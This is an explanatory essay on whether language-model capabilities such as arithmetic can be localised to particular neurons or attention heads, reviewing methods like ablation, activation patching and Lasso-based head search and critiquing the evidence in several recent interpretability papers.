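# Whether capabilities in language models can be separated from knowledge and tasks

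## What capability, task and knowledge mean, and how parts of a network are tested

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. One such network can add numbers, write computer programs and name the capital of France. It learns all these abilities through the same training, and they all use the same set of numerical weights, the model's parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the computations inside neural networks, have asked whether an ability such as arithmetic has its own part of the network, separate from the parts that hold facts. They disagree, partly because they define abilities differently and alter the network in different ways to find them.

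### One sum, three tasks

A *task* is one kind of problem with a fixed instruction and scoring rule, and researchers usually represent it by one dataset. For example, a model can answer 23 + 34, write a line of Python code that would print the answer, or judge whether "23 + 34 = 58" is right. These are three different tasks, even though they all involve the same sum. A *format* is the form in which someone puts a question and the model answers it. The sum can be an open question, for instance, or come with four options lettered A to D.

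To write the Python code, the model has to know that `print` puts a value on the screen. That is a *knowledge item*, one fact that a model can state, like the capital of a given country. The model doesn't have to add, because the computer will do that. To give the answer directly, the model has to add, or at least produce 57 somehow. Arithmetic is the standard example of a *capability*, an ability that a model can use across many tasks and with many knowledge items.

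The third task, checking the sum, may not need arithmetic, although it seems to. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) planted errors in short worked solutions and studied how four small models caught them. The models relied heavily on attention heads (components that copy information between positions in the text) that check whether the numbers in a solution match as written. If a solution reads "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples", a model can catch the error by noticing that 13 and 16 differ. So researchers need to test which capability a task uses, because the task's name is a poor guide.

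The line between a knowledge item and a capability can also blur, because the model might have memorised "23 + 34 = 57" as a fact. Authors use the words loosely too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes work on "capability circuits" in which researchers define the capability as a dataset of queries that exercise it, which is a task on the definitions above. A study that uses only one such dataset can find the machinery for it, but can't show whether the same machinery serves any other.

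### Three hypotheses about what the structure follows

If a researcher finds the part of a network that a model uses to answer a certain batch of sums directly, and switches that part off, what else does the model get worse at?

The item-level hypothesis is that the structure follows single facts. Its best-known version is the claim that "knowledge neurons" hold particular facts. The damage should then affect the sums in the batch, in any task that needs them, but not new sums. The task-level hypothesis is that the structure follows the kind of problem. New sums should then fail along with the old ones, but a word problem about apples that needs the same addition should be unaffected. The capability-level hypothesis predicts that the damage will affect arithmetic in every task that needs it.

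| Hypothesis | New sums, asked directly | Old sums inside a word problem | Old sums turned into Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item-level | Survive | Fail | Survive |
| Task-level | Fail | Survive | Survive |
| Capability-level | Fail | Fail | Survive |

All three hypotheses predict the same result in the Python column, so it serves as a control. If the Python fails too, the researcher has probably removed something more general, such as whatever the model uses to process numbers. The researcher should also control for format. If the sums were multiple-choice questions, this means testing multiple-choice questions about capitals, in case the missing part handled lettered options rather than addition. It is also possible that no row of the table is right, because the network assembles every ability from parts that many abilities share. Damage would then impair many tasks to different degrees.

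*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence for the capability-level view. Across six models and four capabilities, switching off a few attention heads substantially degraded the target task and left other capabilities largely intact. However, the paper switches between the terms "task" and "capability", and this result fits the task-level hypothesis equally well unless switching off the same heads also degrades a second task that needs the same capability.

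### What it is to have a capability

It isn't obvious when a model has a capability. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from an old idea about human abilities, that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. On their account, a model can do X just when there are some background conditions (a prompt, a way of sampling the output and so on) in which the following holds reliably across many queries: if the model's output is best explained by its being directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X. They call the "if" part "trying" for convenience, but take no stand on whether a model really tries to do anything.

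The conditional is needed because a model can give a right answer by accident. A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly without adding. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change, say from 23 to 24, and stays the same when only the phrasing changes, say from "23 + 34" to "the sum of 23 and 34". The model told to output 57 fails the first condition. A model told to pick a random number between 50 and 60 might also output 57, but it would fail the second condition, since its answer would probably change when someone reworded the question.

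This worry extends beyond trick prompts. Harding and Sharadin cite BERT, an older language model that scored well on tests of whether one statement follows from others. McCoy and colleagues (2019) traced much of that score to three rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote to make these rules give the wrong answer.

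Harding and Sharadin also distinguish a query (such as the pair 23 and 34) from the prompt that presents it, and both from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of queries with a scoring method. A model may fail under one prompt and succeed under another with no change in its capability. The definition therefore requires only that a model succeed reliably under *some* conditions, and for the same reason a low benchmark score is weak evidence that a capability is missing.

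The definition does not settle whether anything inside the network corresponds to the capability. There are 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. If a model had memorised all 8,100 sums, its answers would depend on the numbers and not on the phrasing, and the same would be true of a model with a general procedure for carrying digits. Both can therefore add two-digit numbers. Harding and Sharadin accept this kind of consequence in their example of Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, they think it fair to say that he could detect forgeries. Yet the memorising model has item-level structure, while the other model might have a single part for addition.

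They acknowledge that their behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that finding the best explanation of an output may require looking inside the model and intervening there. So a model can be capable of arithmetic without having an arithmetic part.

### The parts on offer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers at each token position. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The list just before the prediction is therefore the token's original numbers plus everything the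 components have added.

Two kinds of component matter for the evidence on capabilities. *Attention heads* bring information from earlier positions to the current one, in proportions that each head computes afresh for each text. Feed-forward layers, also called MLP layers, work on one position at a time, and their hidden units are the *neurons*. The output of a feed-forward layer is a sum with one term per neuron,

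$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_u n_u \, w_u ,$$

where $n_u$ is the activation of neuron $u$ on this input and $w_u$ is a fixed vector that the model learned in training. Setting $n_u$ to zero takes exactly one term out of the sum. Later layers then work from a slightly different stream, so the effects can travel a long way.

A *circuit* is a subset of a model's components and connections that is enough, or nearly enough, to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. Circuits can be very small. In the error-detection study, between 100 and 900 connections, less than 0.1% of the total, reproduced the models' behaviour on a given sentence template almost exactly.

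Many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many features. If so, switching off one neuron removes part of several abilities at once, and an ability that looks scattered across thousands of neurons may be compact when described as a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Neurons with several roles can arise even in networks that have enough neurons to give every feature its own.

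### Removing, swapping and estimating

The simplest test is *ablation*. The researcher switches a component off, by setting its output to zero or to a reference value such as its average, and looks at what fails. Failures are harder to interpret than they may seem, partly because other components may compensate for the missing one.

*Activation patching* swaps activity between two runs of the same model. Bertolazzi and colleagues set it out in three passes. In the clean run, the model gets a prompt on which it shows the behaviour of interest, and the researcher saves a component's activations. In the corrupted run, the model gets a closely related prompt that leads to a different answer. In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites that one component with the saved activations. If the answer shifts towards that of the clean run, the component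 makes a difference to the behaviour. (In their study the "clean" prompts are, confusingly, the ones with the arithmetic error, because the behaviour of interest is answering "invalid".)

Doing this for every component takes a very large number of runs, so researchers often estimate the effect with *gradient attribution*. The gradient measures how far the output would move if a component's activation changed by a tiny amount, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all components at once. The error-detection study uses a version called edge attribution patching, which scores every connection with two forward passes and one backward pass. These estimates are only linear approximations, and the gradient can be close to zero for a component that matters a lot but has already had its full effect. Integrated gradients, which Ferrando and colleagues describe for input words, reduce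 this problem by adding up the gradient along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

### Necessity, sufficiency, specificity

These methods produce effects, and the next step is to say what the effects are evidence of. A part is *necessary* for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is *sufficient* if it produces the behaviour when the rest of the network is out of action, or when a researcher adds the part to another model. It is *specific* if removing it harms the target behaviour and leaves others intact. Barez and colleagues turn these into scores:

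- necessity = 1 − (score with the part removed ÷ score of the intact model)
- sufficiency = score with only the part active ÷ score of the intact model
- specificity = size of the effect on the target ÷ total size of the effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours

Suppose a model answers 90% of sums correctly, but only 18% after a researcher switches off a set of neurons. The necessity score is 1 − 18/90, or 0.8. That score means little until the researcher has switched off random sets of the same size and seen less damage, a comparison that Barez and colleagues include in their protocol. Suppose accuracy also falls by 6 points on capitals and 2 on grammar, which serve as controls. Sums account for 72 of the 80 points lost, so specificity is 0.9. If the controls also include word problems, and accuracy on those falls by 72 points too, specificity drops to 72/152, or about 0.47.

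The neurons and the damage are the same in both calculations. The capability-level hypothesis predicts the lower score because word problems need arithmetic, so a researcher who used them as controls would wrongly count that score as a failure. Specificity can be interpreted only after someone decides which tasks belong to the same capability, and that decision is a large part of the dispute.

The error-detection study gives an example of sufficiency. It looked for separate circuits for two kinds of error, one in the sum and one in the final answer. In one model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 49 connections common to both circuits recovered about 79% of the behaviour on errors in the sum and about 83% on errors in the final answer. A small shared set of connections was therefore sufficient for most of the behaviour on two variants of a task, though both variants are still error detection.

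Removing a single part can also mislead, because some tasks are more fragile than others. If removing part A harms sums but not capitals, A may serve arithmetic, or sums may be harder for the model and so suffer first from any damage. In a *double dissociation*, removing part A harms sums more than capitals, and removing part B harms capitals more than sums. General fragility can't explain both results, because sums would have to be the more fragile task in one case and the less fragile in the other. Bertolazzi and colleagues use "structural dissociation" differently, to describe where two processes happen. They found that the models compute sums mainly in higher layers and check them in middle layers.

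### Three meanings of "localised"

*Localising* a behaviour means tying it to a small part of a network. Researchers use the word for at least three kinds of finding.

*Representational localisation* means that a researcher can read the relevant information from a small set of units, for instance by training a simple classifier to predict the answer 57 from a handful of activations. *Causal localisation* means that intervening on a small set of units changes the behaviour in a specific way. *Editable localisation* means that a researcher can change the behaviour as intended by updating a small region of the model's weights, without disturbing much else. In each case, researchers need to define "small" with a number and a unit, because ten attention heads and ten neurons are very different amounts of a network.

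Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A network can encode information without using it for a given task, as appears to happen in the error-detection study. The models encode the correct sum in their higher layers, but most of the checking happens earlier, in lower layers, so the sum seems to play little part in it. Adding activations from higher layers to the residual stream in lower ones made the models much better at catching errors.

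Showing that a component affects how a model performs a task also doesn't show that the component carries information about the task. A component may be necessary for sums because it keeps the residual stream in a state that later layers can handle, even though it carries no information about the sum.

Causal evidence is also a poor guide to where an edit will work. Barez and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues (2023) to show that finding and validating a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over the behaviour. Hase and colleagues scored feed-forward layers by their causal effect on the recall of a fact, then edited those layers to rewrite facts. For ordinary rewriting, the causal score barely predicted which layer would be best to edit. A successful edit also doesn't show where the fact was stored before, because new weights in one region can override a process that runs mainly through another.

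## The case for capability neurons

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, make the boldest claim for the capability-level hypothesis. They argue that a single fact can't be tied to a few neurons, but that a capability such as arithmetic has its own neurons, roughly one in 700 of those in the feed-forward layers. They first try to show that existing methods fail to locate facts. They then compare arithmetic prompts with programming prompts, and finally locate, train and erase neurons for whole datasets. They use GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 2.

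### Looking for single facts

The three methods they test define the location of a fact differently. Dai and colleagues (2021), who introduced knowledge neurons, score each neuron with integrated gradients and keep those with the highest scores, about 15 per fact in this experiment. Meng and colleagues (2022) use causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They add noise to the subject's name so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore clean activations one place at a time to find where this recovers the answer. Yao and colleagues (2024) look for a circuit by discarding every connection whose removal barely changes the probability of the answer.

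Huang and colleagues reason that a method that really locates a fact should find it in the same place whatever the wording. They took 1,000 facts and had GPT-4o rewrite each one four times, for example changing "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" to "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". Then they located each version in GPT-J and compared the results in pairs. The overlap was 37.3% for knowledge neurons, 32.7% for causal tracing (taking the top three layers) and 7.2% for circuits. The paper's introduction instead gives 37.3% for causal tracing and 27.5% for knowledge neurons, but their conference slides repeat the first set, so the introduction is probably wrong.

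Those overlaps are far below perfect agreement but well above chance. GPT-J has 28 layers with 16,384 neurons each, about 459,000 in all, so two random sets of 15 would share about 0.003% of their members. An overlap of 37.3% is some ten thousand times that. For causal tracing, two random picks of three layers out of 28 would share about 11% of their layers on average, and the observed overlap was three times that. Something about the fact, or at least about its subject and relation, leads the methods back to the same places, though not reliably.

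They also checked the evidence that each method's inventors had offered, using another set of factual questions. Doubling the activations of knowledge neurons raised the probability of the right answer for 85.1% of prompts, but doubling those of random neurons did so for 72.3%. Setting knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability for 72.4% of prompts, and setting random ones to zero lowered it for 82.6%, though knowledge neurons should have lowered it more often. This second result is some evidence against knowledge neurons, but the percentages count only the direction of each change. A fall from 0.5000 to 0.4999 counts as much as a fall to zero, and one would expect random neurons to produce mostly tiny falls.

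To test causal tracing, they edited facts in layers other than the one Meng and colleagues had chosen, and the edits worked about as well. This agrees with Hase and colleagues' finding that causal scores poorly predict where an edit will succeed. To test circuits, they ran the located circuit by itself, and it ranked the right answer first only 12.3% of the time.

All of this is decent evidence against three methods. Huang and colleagues sometimes limit their conclusion to methods like these ("existing technologies cannot localize individual knowledge"), but sometimes make the much stronger claim that individual knowledge cannot be localized. A fact could have a compact location that these methods miss, such as a direction spread over many neurons. In *Knowledge Localization*, which shares two authors with Huang and colleagues' paper, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) claim only that the few-neurons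 assumption may be too rigid.

### A sum, or a program for the sum

If facts don't explain which neurons respond, the kind of work may. To test this, Huang and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt is a request for the correct answer to a sum such as 1+1, and the other is a request for Python code for the same sum. Only the first requires the model to add, as the earlier example of 23 + 34 showed. The design is good because it distinguishes between two hypotheses. The item-level hypothesis predicts that the two prompts in a pair will share neurons, and the capability-level hypothesis predicts that all the calculation prompts will.

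They located neurons for every prompt with Dai and colleagues' method and report a "coincidence rate" of 15.6% between the two prompts in a pair, 7.3% among all the calculation prompts and 8.6% among all the programming prompts. They conclude that what a set of data has in common corresponds to parameters. Taken at face value, the rates suggest the opposite, because the neurons for prompts that share a sum overlap about twice as much as those for prompts that share only a capability.

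The numbers aren't comparable, however, because the formulas differ. Write $P_k^1$ for the set of neurons located for calculation prompt $k$, $P_k^2$ for the set located for its programming partner, $n$ for the number of pairs, $L$ for the number of layers and $J$ for the number of neurons in a layer. In slightly tidied form, the rates are

$$C^{1,2} = \frac{1}{nLJ}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \left|P_k^1 \cap P_k^2\right|, \qquad C^{1,1} = \frac{1}{LJ}\left|\bigcap_{k=1}^{n} P_k^1\right| .$$

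$C^{1,2}$ averages 1,000 intersections of two sets. $C^{1,1}$ is a single intersection of 1,000 sets, so adding a prompt can shrink it but never enlarge it. If each set held a random 90% of all neurons, two sets would share about 81% of the network, while 1,000 sets would share essentially none. A 7.3% core shared across 1,000 prompts could therefore be striking, even though the pairwise average is higher, at 15.6%.

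The experiment lacks the baseline needed to judge whether this result is striking. One such baseline would be the intersection of the sets for 500 calculation prompts and 500 programming prompts mixed together. If about 7% remained there too, the shared neurons would be ones that respond to any short prompt containing an equation, and the 7.3% and the 8.6% could be largely the same neurons. Only a mixed intersection well below 7% would suggest that calculation has neurons of its own. Even then, neurons that process the wording would be as likely to remain in the calculation intersection as neurons that add, because every calculation prompt contains the same instruction in the same words.

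The denominator is also odd. $LJ$ is the total number of neurons, so 15.6% would mean about 72,000 neurons in a model the size of GPT-J, yet the same method found about 15 neurons per factual prompt. The located sets may have been much larger here, or the percentages may be fractions of the located set. If they are fractions of the located set, and the sets again held about 15 neurons, a common core of 7.3% is roughly one neuron.

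### Scoring neurons over a whole dataset

Their own method, Commonality Neuron Localization, gives up on single prompts and scores each neuron over a whole dataset. For neuron $u$ with activation $n_u$, the score is

$$\text{Score}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D}\left[\frac{1}{Y}\sum_{m=1}^{Y} \frac{\bar n_u}{S}\sum_{s=0}^{S} \frac{\partial P\left(y_m \mid z_m,\ n_u = \tfrac{s}{S}\,\bar n_u\right)}{\partial n_u}\right].$$

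Here $x$ is a question from dataset $D$ and $y$ is its correct answer, which is $Y$ tokens long. For each answer token $y_m$, the model gets $z_m$, which is the question plus the answer tokens before $y_m$. The method moves the neuron from zero to its normal activation $\bar n_u$ in 19 steps. At each step it measures the gradient of the correct token's probability with respect to the neuron's activation. It adds up these gradients, multiplies the sum by $\bar n_u$, and averages the result over the answer tokens and then over the dataset.

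The inner sum approximates the integral of a derivative, so for a single neuron it roughly equals the drop in the correct token's probability when that neuron alone is ablated (set to zero). If the model gives "57" a probability of 0.80 normally and 0.77 without the neuron, the score is about 0.03.

A neuron counts as a "commonality neuron" if its score lies far from the average:

$$\left|\text{Score}(u) - \text{mean}\right| > \sigma \cdot \text{var}, \qquad \sigma = 6 .$$

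The printed formula uses the variance, very likely in place of the standard deviation by mistake. If the standard deviation were 0.001, the variance would be 0.000001, and nearly every neuron would pass. But only 0.08% to 0.28% of neurons pass, depending on the model and dataset. For Llama2-7B and GSM8K, a collection of school maths word problems, 0.14% pass, or about 490 neurons.

Taking the absolute value of the difference matters more, because it also selects neurons with strongly negative scores, whose activity makes the correct answer less likely. The located set for maths may therefore include both neurons that help and neurons that hinder, and erasing all of them at once could raise or lower accuracy.

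Huang and colleagues tested the method by splitting each dataset into two parts, locating neurons separately on each and comparing the results. On Llama2-7B, the overlap was 96.42% for GSM8K, 97.93% for Emotion (short texts with emotion labels) and 90.14% for Code25K (code snippets). The overlap never fell below 83% across the three models and five datasets. It rose as they added data and then levelled off.

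So the neurons are stable. They set this 96.4% beside the 37.3% for knowledge neurons, and count the gap as evidence that capabilities have locations and facts don't. But the 37.3% compares one prompt with one paraphrase, while the 96.4% compares averages over hundreds of problems, and averaging removes noise whatever the subject. Suppose that the neuron scores from two single maths problems correlate at a feeble 0.05. The Spearman-Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how reliable a longer test will be, gives the correlation between averages over 800 problems each:

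$$\frac{800 \times 0.05}{1 + 799 \times 0.05} \approx 0.98 .$$

A dataset that mixed maths, film reviews and code would probably pass the same test, because each half would contain the same mixture. A fair comparison of facts and capabilities would either pool several hundred rewordings of a single fact or score maths problems one at a time. High overlap between two halves of GSM8K also does not show whether film reviews would yield the same neurons.

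### Training the located neurons

The stronger evidence comes from interventions. In the "enhance" experiment, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the models (trained them further on one dataset) in three ways. They trained only the located neurons (about 0.15% of the total), only an equal number of random neurons, or everything except the located neurons, which they set to zero. The table gives Llama2-7B's accuracy in percent after ten passes through the data.

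| Neurons trained | GSM8K | Emotion | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 17.63 | 40.80 |
| Random | 5.25 | 14.99 | 53.05 |
| Located | 25.75 | 44.93 | 55.68 |
| All except located | 25.06 | 49.99 | 46.48 |

The Emotion column is impressive. Training a few hundred well-chosen neurons works nearly as well as training the remaining 99.85% of the network, while training random neurons achieves nothing. This shows where training is efficient, which the last section called editable localisation. One would also expect this result from how the method picks neurons. A high score means that the probability of the right answer is sensitive to that neuron, so small changes there have a large effect, whether or not the neuron held any of the capability beforehand.

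Other evidence suggests that the parts of a model an ability uses can differ from the parts that training changes. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares a general Qwen model with a maths-trained model from the same family. The 1% of channels (individual dimensions within a layer) whose activations differed most between the two models overlapped by only 3.8% to 5.6% with the 1% whose weights differed most, compared with the 1% overlap expected by chance.

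The GSM8K scores show no sign that a network needs the located neurons to learn maths. With those neurons set to zero, Llama2-7B still reaches 25%. After ten passes, GPT-J scores 32.00% with the located neurons at zero and everything else trained, against 27.38% when only the located neurons are trained. The 32.00% is the highest GSM8K score in the experiment. The rest of the network may have learned a new way to do maths, but then the located neurons are at most one of several places that can hold the capability.

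I would trust the GSM8K numbers even less than this implies, one might say, and the reason is the figure of 25% itself.

GSM8K normally asks for a number, but Huang and colleagues list "some multiple choice" among the skills that their maths tasks need. They don't give the number of options. If there were four, guessing would yield 25%, which is where nearly every successful run ends up. Even random neurons reach 24.31% after five passes when a looser threshold admits more of them. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught Llama2-7B only to name an option. The original score of exactly zero also fits this explanation, since a model that can add a little should get a few answers right if it replies in the required form. If so, only GPT-J's 32% suggests any arithmetic.

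The best evidence that the located neurons are necessary is in the Code25K column. Llama2-7B scores 46.48% when the located neurons are set to zero and everything else is trained for ten passes. It scores 53.05% when the located neurons are left in place and a few hundred random neurons are trained. GPT-J shows the same pattern. Something in the located set therefore seems hard to replace. Confirming this would take a run with a random set at zero and everything else trained, because training nearly the whole network may itself keep the code score low.

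### Erasing them

In the "erase" experiment, Huang and colleagues set the neurons they had located to zero, without further training. Llama2-7B's score fell from 17.63% to 3.38% on Emotion and from 40.80% to 32.77% on Code25K. Erasing random neurons changed neither score by more than 0.13 points. The larger model's scores fell further, by 26.58 points on Emotion and 27.89 on Code25K.

These are real causal effects, but the experiment can't show whether the erasure harms arithmetic. Llama2-7B scored 0.00% on GSM8K before the erasure and Llama2-13B scored 0.38%, so the scores had almost no room to fall. Maths is the capability in the paper's headline result, and it is the only one for which the experiment could not have shown damage. Prompts with a few worked examples, or a model better at maths, might have raised the starting score enough to detect a drop.

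Comparing candidate neurons with random ones is also a fairly weak test. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) tests "H-Neurons", a small set that earlier work had linked to a model's false statements. Intervening on them had a clear effect compared with random neurons from the same layers. But they belonged to large clusters of highly correlated neurons, and resampling the data changed which neurons the method selected. The paper concludes that a causal effect alone doesn't establish a unique location.

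### Damage and gains on other datasets

A capability should generalise beyond the dataset used to find it, and Huang and colleagues rightly test for this. Their main example is MetaMath, a second set of maths problems. Training the neurons located using GSM8K raised Llama2-7B's score on MetaMath by 22 points, and the neurons located using the two datasets overlap by 92%.

MetaMath is an easy test, though, because many of its questions closely resemble the ones used for training. Yu and colleagues (2023) made it by rewriting problems from GSM8K and from a harder collection called MATH. The appendix also contains the control runs for Llama2-7B, which change how the results should be interpreted. The figures are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

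| Training data | Neurons trained | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | Imdb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Located | +25 | +22 | −4.1 | +10 | +12 |
| GSM8K | Random | +5.2 | +3.4 | −3.8 | +7.3 | +12 |
| GSM8K | All except located | +25 | +24 | −4.5 | −29 | +5.2 |
| Emotion | Located | +24 | +25 | +26 | +35 | +12 |
| Emotion | All except located | +1.4 | +0.4 | +32 | −26 | +4.5 |

Transfer from GSM8K to MetaMath is slightly larger without the located neurons (24 points) than through them (22 points). In GPT-J, it is 30 points without them, 26 through them and 24 through random neurons. Training on one maths dataset does improve performance on the other, but the located neurons aren't needed for that.

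More surprisingly, training on emotion labels (fourth row) raised the GSM8K score by 24 points and the MetaMath score by 25, a larger MetaMath gain than training on GSM8K produced. The model could easily have learned to reply with one of the listed options, which is more plausible than learning arithmetic from emotion labels. Huang and colleagues note that GSM8K and Emotion both involve multiple choice. The last row fits this explanation, because the maths gain almost disappears when the located neurons are set to zero. The Emotion neurons in Llama2-7B may therefore handle an answer format. The results for GPT-J don't support this, because training on Emotion without the located neurons still adds 24 points to GSM8K.

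Erasure gives the most direct test of specificity, since the researchers measured the damage on all five datasets.

| Model | Neurons erased | GSM8K | MetaMath | Emotion | Imdb | Code25K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | GSM8K | 0 | 0 | −16 | −37 | −4.2 |
| Llama2-7B | Emotion | 0 | +0.05 | −14 | −36 | −5.8 |
| Llama2-7B | Code25K | 0 | +0.15 | −16 | −2.6 | −8 |
| Llama2-13B | GSM8K | −0.37 | +0.35 | −16 | +36 | −4.3 |
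| Llama2-13B | Emotion | +0.12 | +0.75 | −27 | +1.9 | −6.7 |
| Llama2-13B | Code25K | −0.37 | −0.35 | −32 | −12 | −28 |

In Llama2-7B, erasing the maths neurons harms performance on sentiment datasets about as much as erasing the Emotion neurons does. Erasing the maths neurons lowers the score by 16 points on Emotion and 37 on Imdb, a set of film reviews, while erasing the Emotion neurons lowers it by 14 and 36. Huang and colleagues, however, state on their slides that training or erasing capability neurons has "little impact on other types of datasets".

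The code neurons do only a little better. Erasing them in Llama2-7B lowers the score on code by 8 points and the score on Emotion by twice as much. The specificity score from the last section is therefore 8 out of about 27, or 0.3. In the 13B model it is about 0.39.

There is one double dissociation in the smaller model. Erasing the Emotion neurons hurts Imdb much more than code, and erasing the code neurons hurts code more than Imdb. We would expect this pattern if capabilities had separate parts, but it doesn't hold in the larger model, where erasing the Emotion neurons slightly improves Imdb and harms code.

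The strangest result in the table is that removing the maths neurons raised Llama2-13B's score on Imdb by 36 points, while the same operation lowered the 7B model's by 37. Removing parts of a network can raise a score. Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, found that switching off at most three attention heads lifted one small model from 70.4% to 83.5% on arithmetic. They suggest, using a simplified model, that this can happen when two tasks need to use the same feature in conflicting ways. The difference of over 70 points between two sizes of the same model still needs explaining. Erasure may change which answer the model favours by default, which could greatly raise or lower the score on a test with few possible answers.

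If sentiment analysis had its own neurons, the sets located for Emotion and Imdb should overlap about as much as those for GSM8K and MetaMath. But Emotion and Imdb share 43% of their neurons, about the same as GSM8K and Imdb (42%). Code25K shares only 13% to 15% with each of the other datasets, and its answers also look the least like theirs.

Huang and colleagues explain the overlap by calling the located neurons a "collection" of capabilities. GSM8K needs maths, multiple choice and comprehension, while Emotion needs sentiment analysis, multiple choice and comprehension, so their sets of neurons share members. They also welcome the finding that training the located neurons improves performance on other datasets, by 11 points on average in Llama2-7B. This is a sensible view of what a dataset requires, but it gives up the claim that the method finds an individual capability. The method finds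 neurons for whatever a dataset needs, without separating the capabilities involved.

The sorting could start with the existing sets of neurons. One could erase only the GSM8K neurons that are not also Emotion neurons, in a model that can do the maths, and test whether performance falls on arithmetic but not on film reviews. Nguyen and colleagues cite the paper as identifying neurons associated with shared capabilities, but their own experiments concern attention heads and don't retest that finding.

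The closest later experiment keeps the arithmetic fixed and varies its form. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) locates neurons separately for arithmetic in symbols, in words and in code, then identifies those common to all three. Within the late feed-forward layers, keeping only 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer preserved nearly all of the model's addition and subtraction performance, while multiplication and division needed more. Knocking out the shared neurons quickly ruined performance, while knocking out the same number of random ones did little. Because the neurons had to appear in all three forms, a single instruction or answer format can't easily explain them. The experiment is therefore better evidence for arithmetic neurons than the GSM8K results, at least for necessity and sufficiency in those layers. Showing that the neurons are specific to arithmetic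 would require the same knockout on tasks without arithmetic.

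## The case for capability-specific attention heads

Erasing the neurons that Huang and colleagues found for one capability often damaged other capabilities just as badly. Attention heads separate capabilities more cleanly. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Anna Bair and three colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University report that maths, coding, swearing and rhyming each depend on a handful of heads. In a summary for lay readers, they write that five heads out of more than a thousand can be responsible for a model's ability to do maths. They tested three of Meta's Llama 3 models and three of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

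### Finding five heads among a thousand

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. The obvious way to find the ones that matter for maths is to set each head's output to zero in turn and test the model on maths problems each time, which takes 1,024 evaluations. A more careful "greedy" search removes the head whose loss lowers the maths score most, repeats the sweep without it, and continues until it has found five heads, which takes 5,120 evaluations.

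Bair and colleagues switch off heads in random groups instead:

1. They pick a small share of the heads at random, usually 1% to 5%, and switch them all off together.
2. They give the damaged model about 100 questions from one dataset and record its accuracy.
3. They restore the heads and repeat this with other random groups, 100 or 200 times in all, balancing the groups so that every head is off about equally often.
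4. They use a regression to estimate how much each head contributed to the falls in accuracy, and keep the five heads with the largest estimated harm.

The regression treats the accuracy $y_i$ in run $i$ as a sum,

$$y_i \approx \beta_0 + \sum_j \Phi_{ij}\, x_j ,$$

where $\beta_0$ is the accuracy with no heads removed, $\Phi_{ij}$ is 1 if head $j$ is off in run $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $x_j$ is the change in accuracy that removing head $j$ causes. With 100 runs and 1,024 unknowns, infinitely many solutions fit. The Lasso, a standard form of regression, chooses among them by minimising

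$$\frac{1}{2M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big(y_i-\beta_0-\sum_j \Phi_{ij}x_j\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j |x_j| ,$$

where $M$ is the number of runs. The first term penalises a poor fit. The second charges for every point of effect that the solution assigns to any head, so most heads end up with an effect of exactly zero.

A toy case shows how this works. Take a model with eight heads that gets 80% of questions right when intact.

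| Run | Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 50% |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 50% |

The results are consistent with only head 5 having an effect, where turning it off lowers the score by 30 points, since it is off in runs 2 and 3 and on in run 1. They are also consistent with heads 6 and 7 each lowering the score by 30 points when turned off. The Lasso selects the first explanation because its effects add up to 30 points rather than 60.

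Now suppose that head 4 matters too, and that switching it off lowers the score by 10 points. Run 1 then gives 70%, and the other runs still give 50%. The right answer is 30 points for head 5 and 10 for head 4, which add up to 40. But 20 points for head 5 and 10 for head 1 would fit the results just as well and add up to only 30, so the Lasso selects that answer even though head 1 has no effect. A fourth run with head 1 off and heads 4 and 5 on would rule it out. The method needs more runs when more heads matter.

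The method assumes sparsity, meaning that only a few heads matter much for a given task, and additivity, meaning that removing several heads together lowers performance by about the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. Both assumptions hold in the toy case by construction.

### Why a hundred runs might be enough

There are about 9.3 trillion ways to choose 5 heads out of 1,024. If each run rules out half of the remaining possibilities, 43 runs narrow them to about one. Doubling the number of heads in the model adds only about five runs, one for each head that matters, so the number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of heads.

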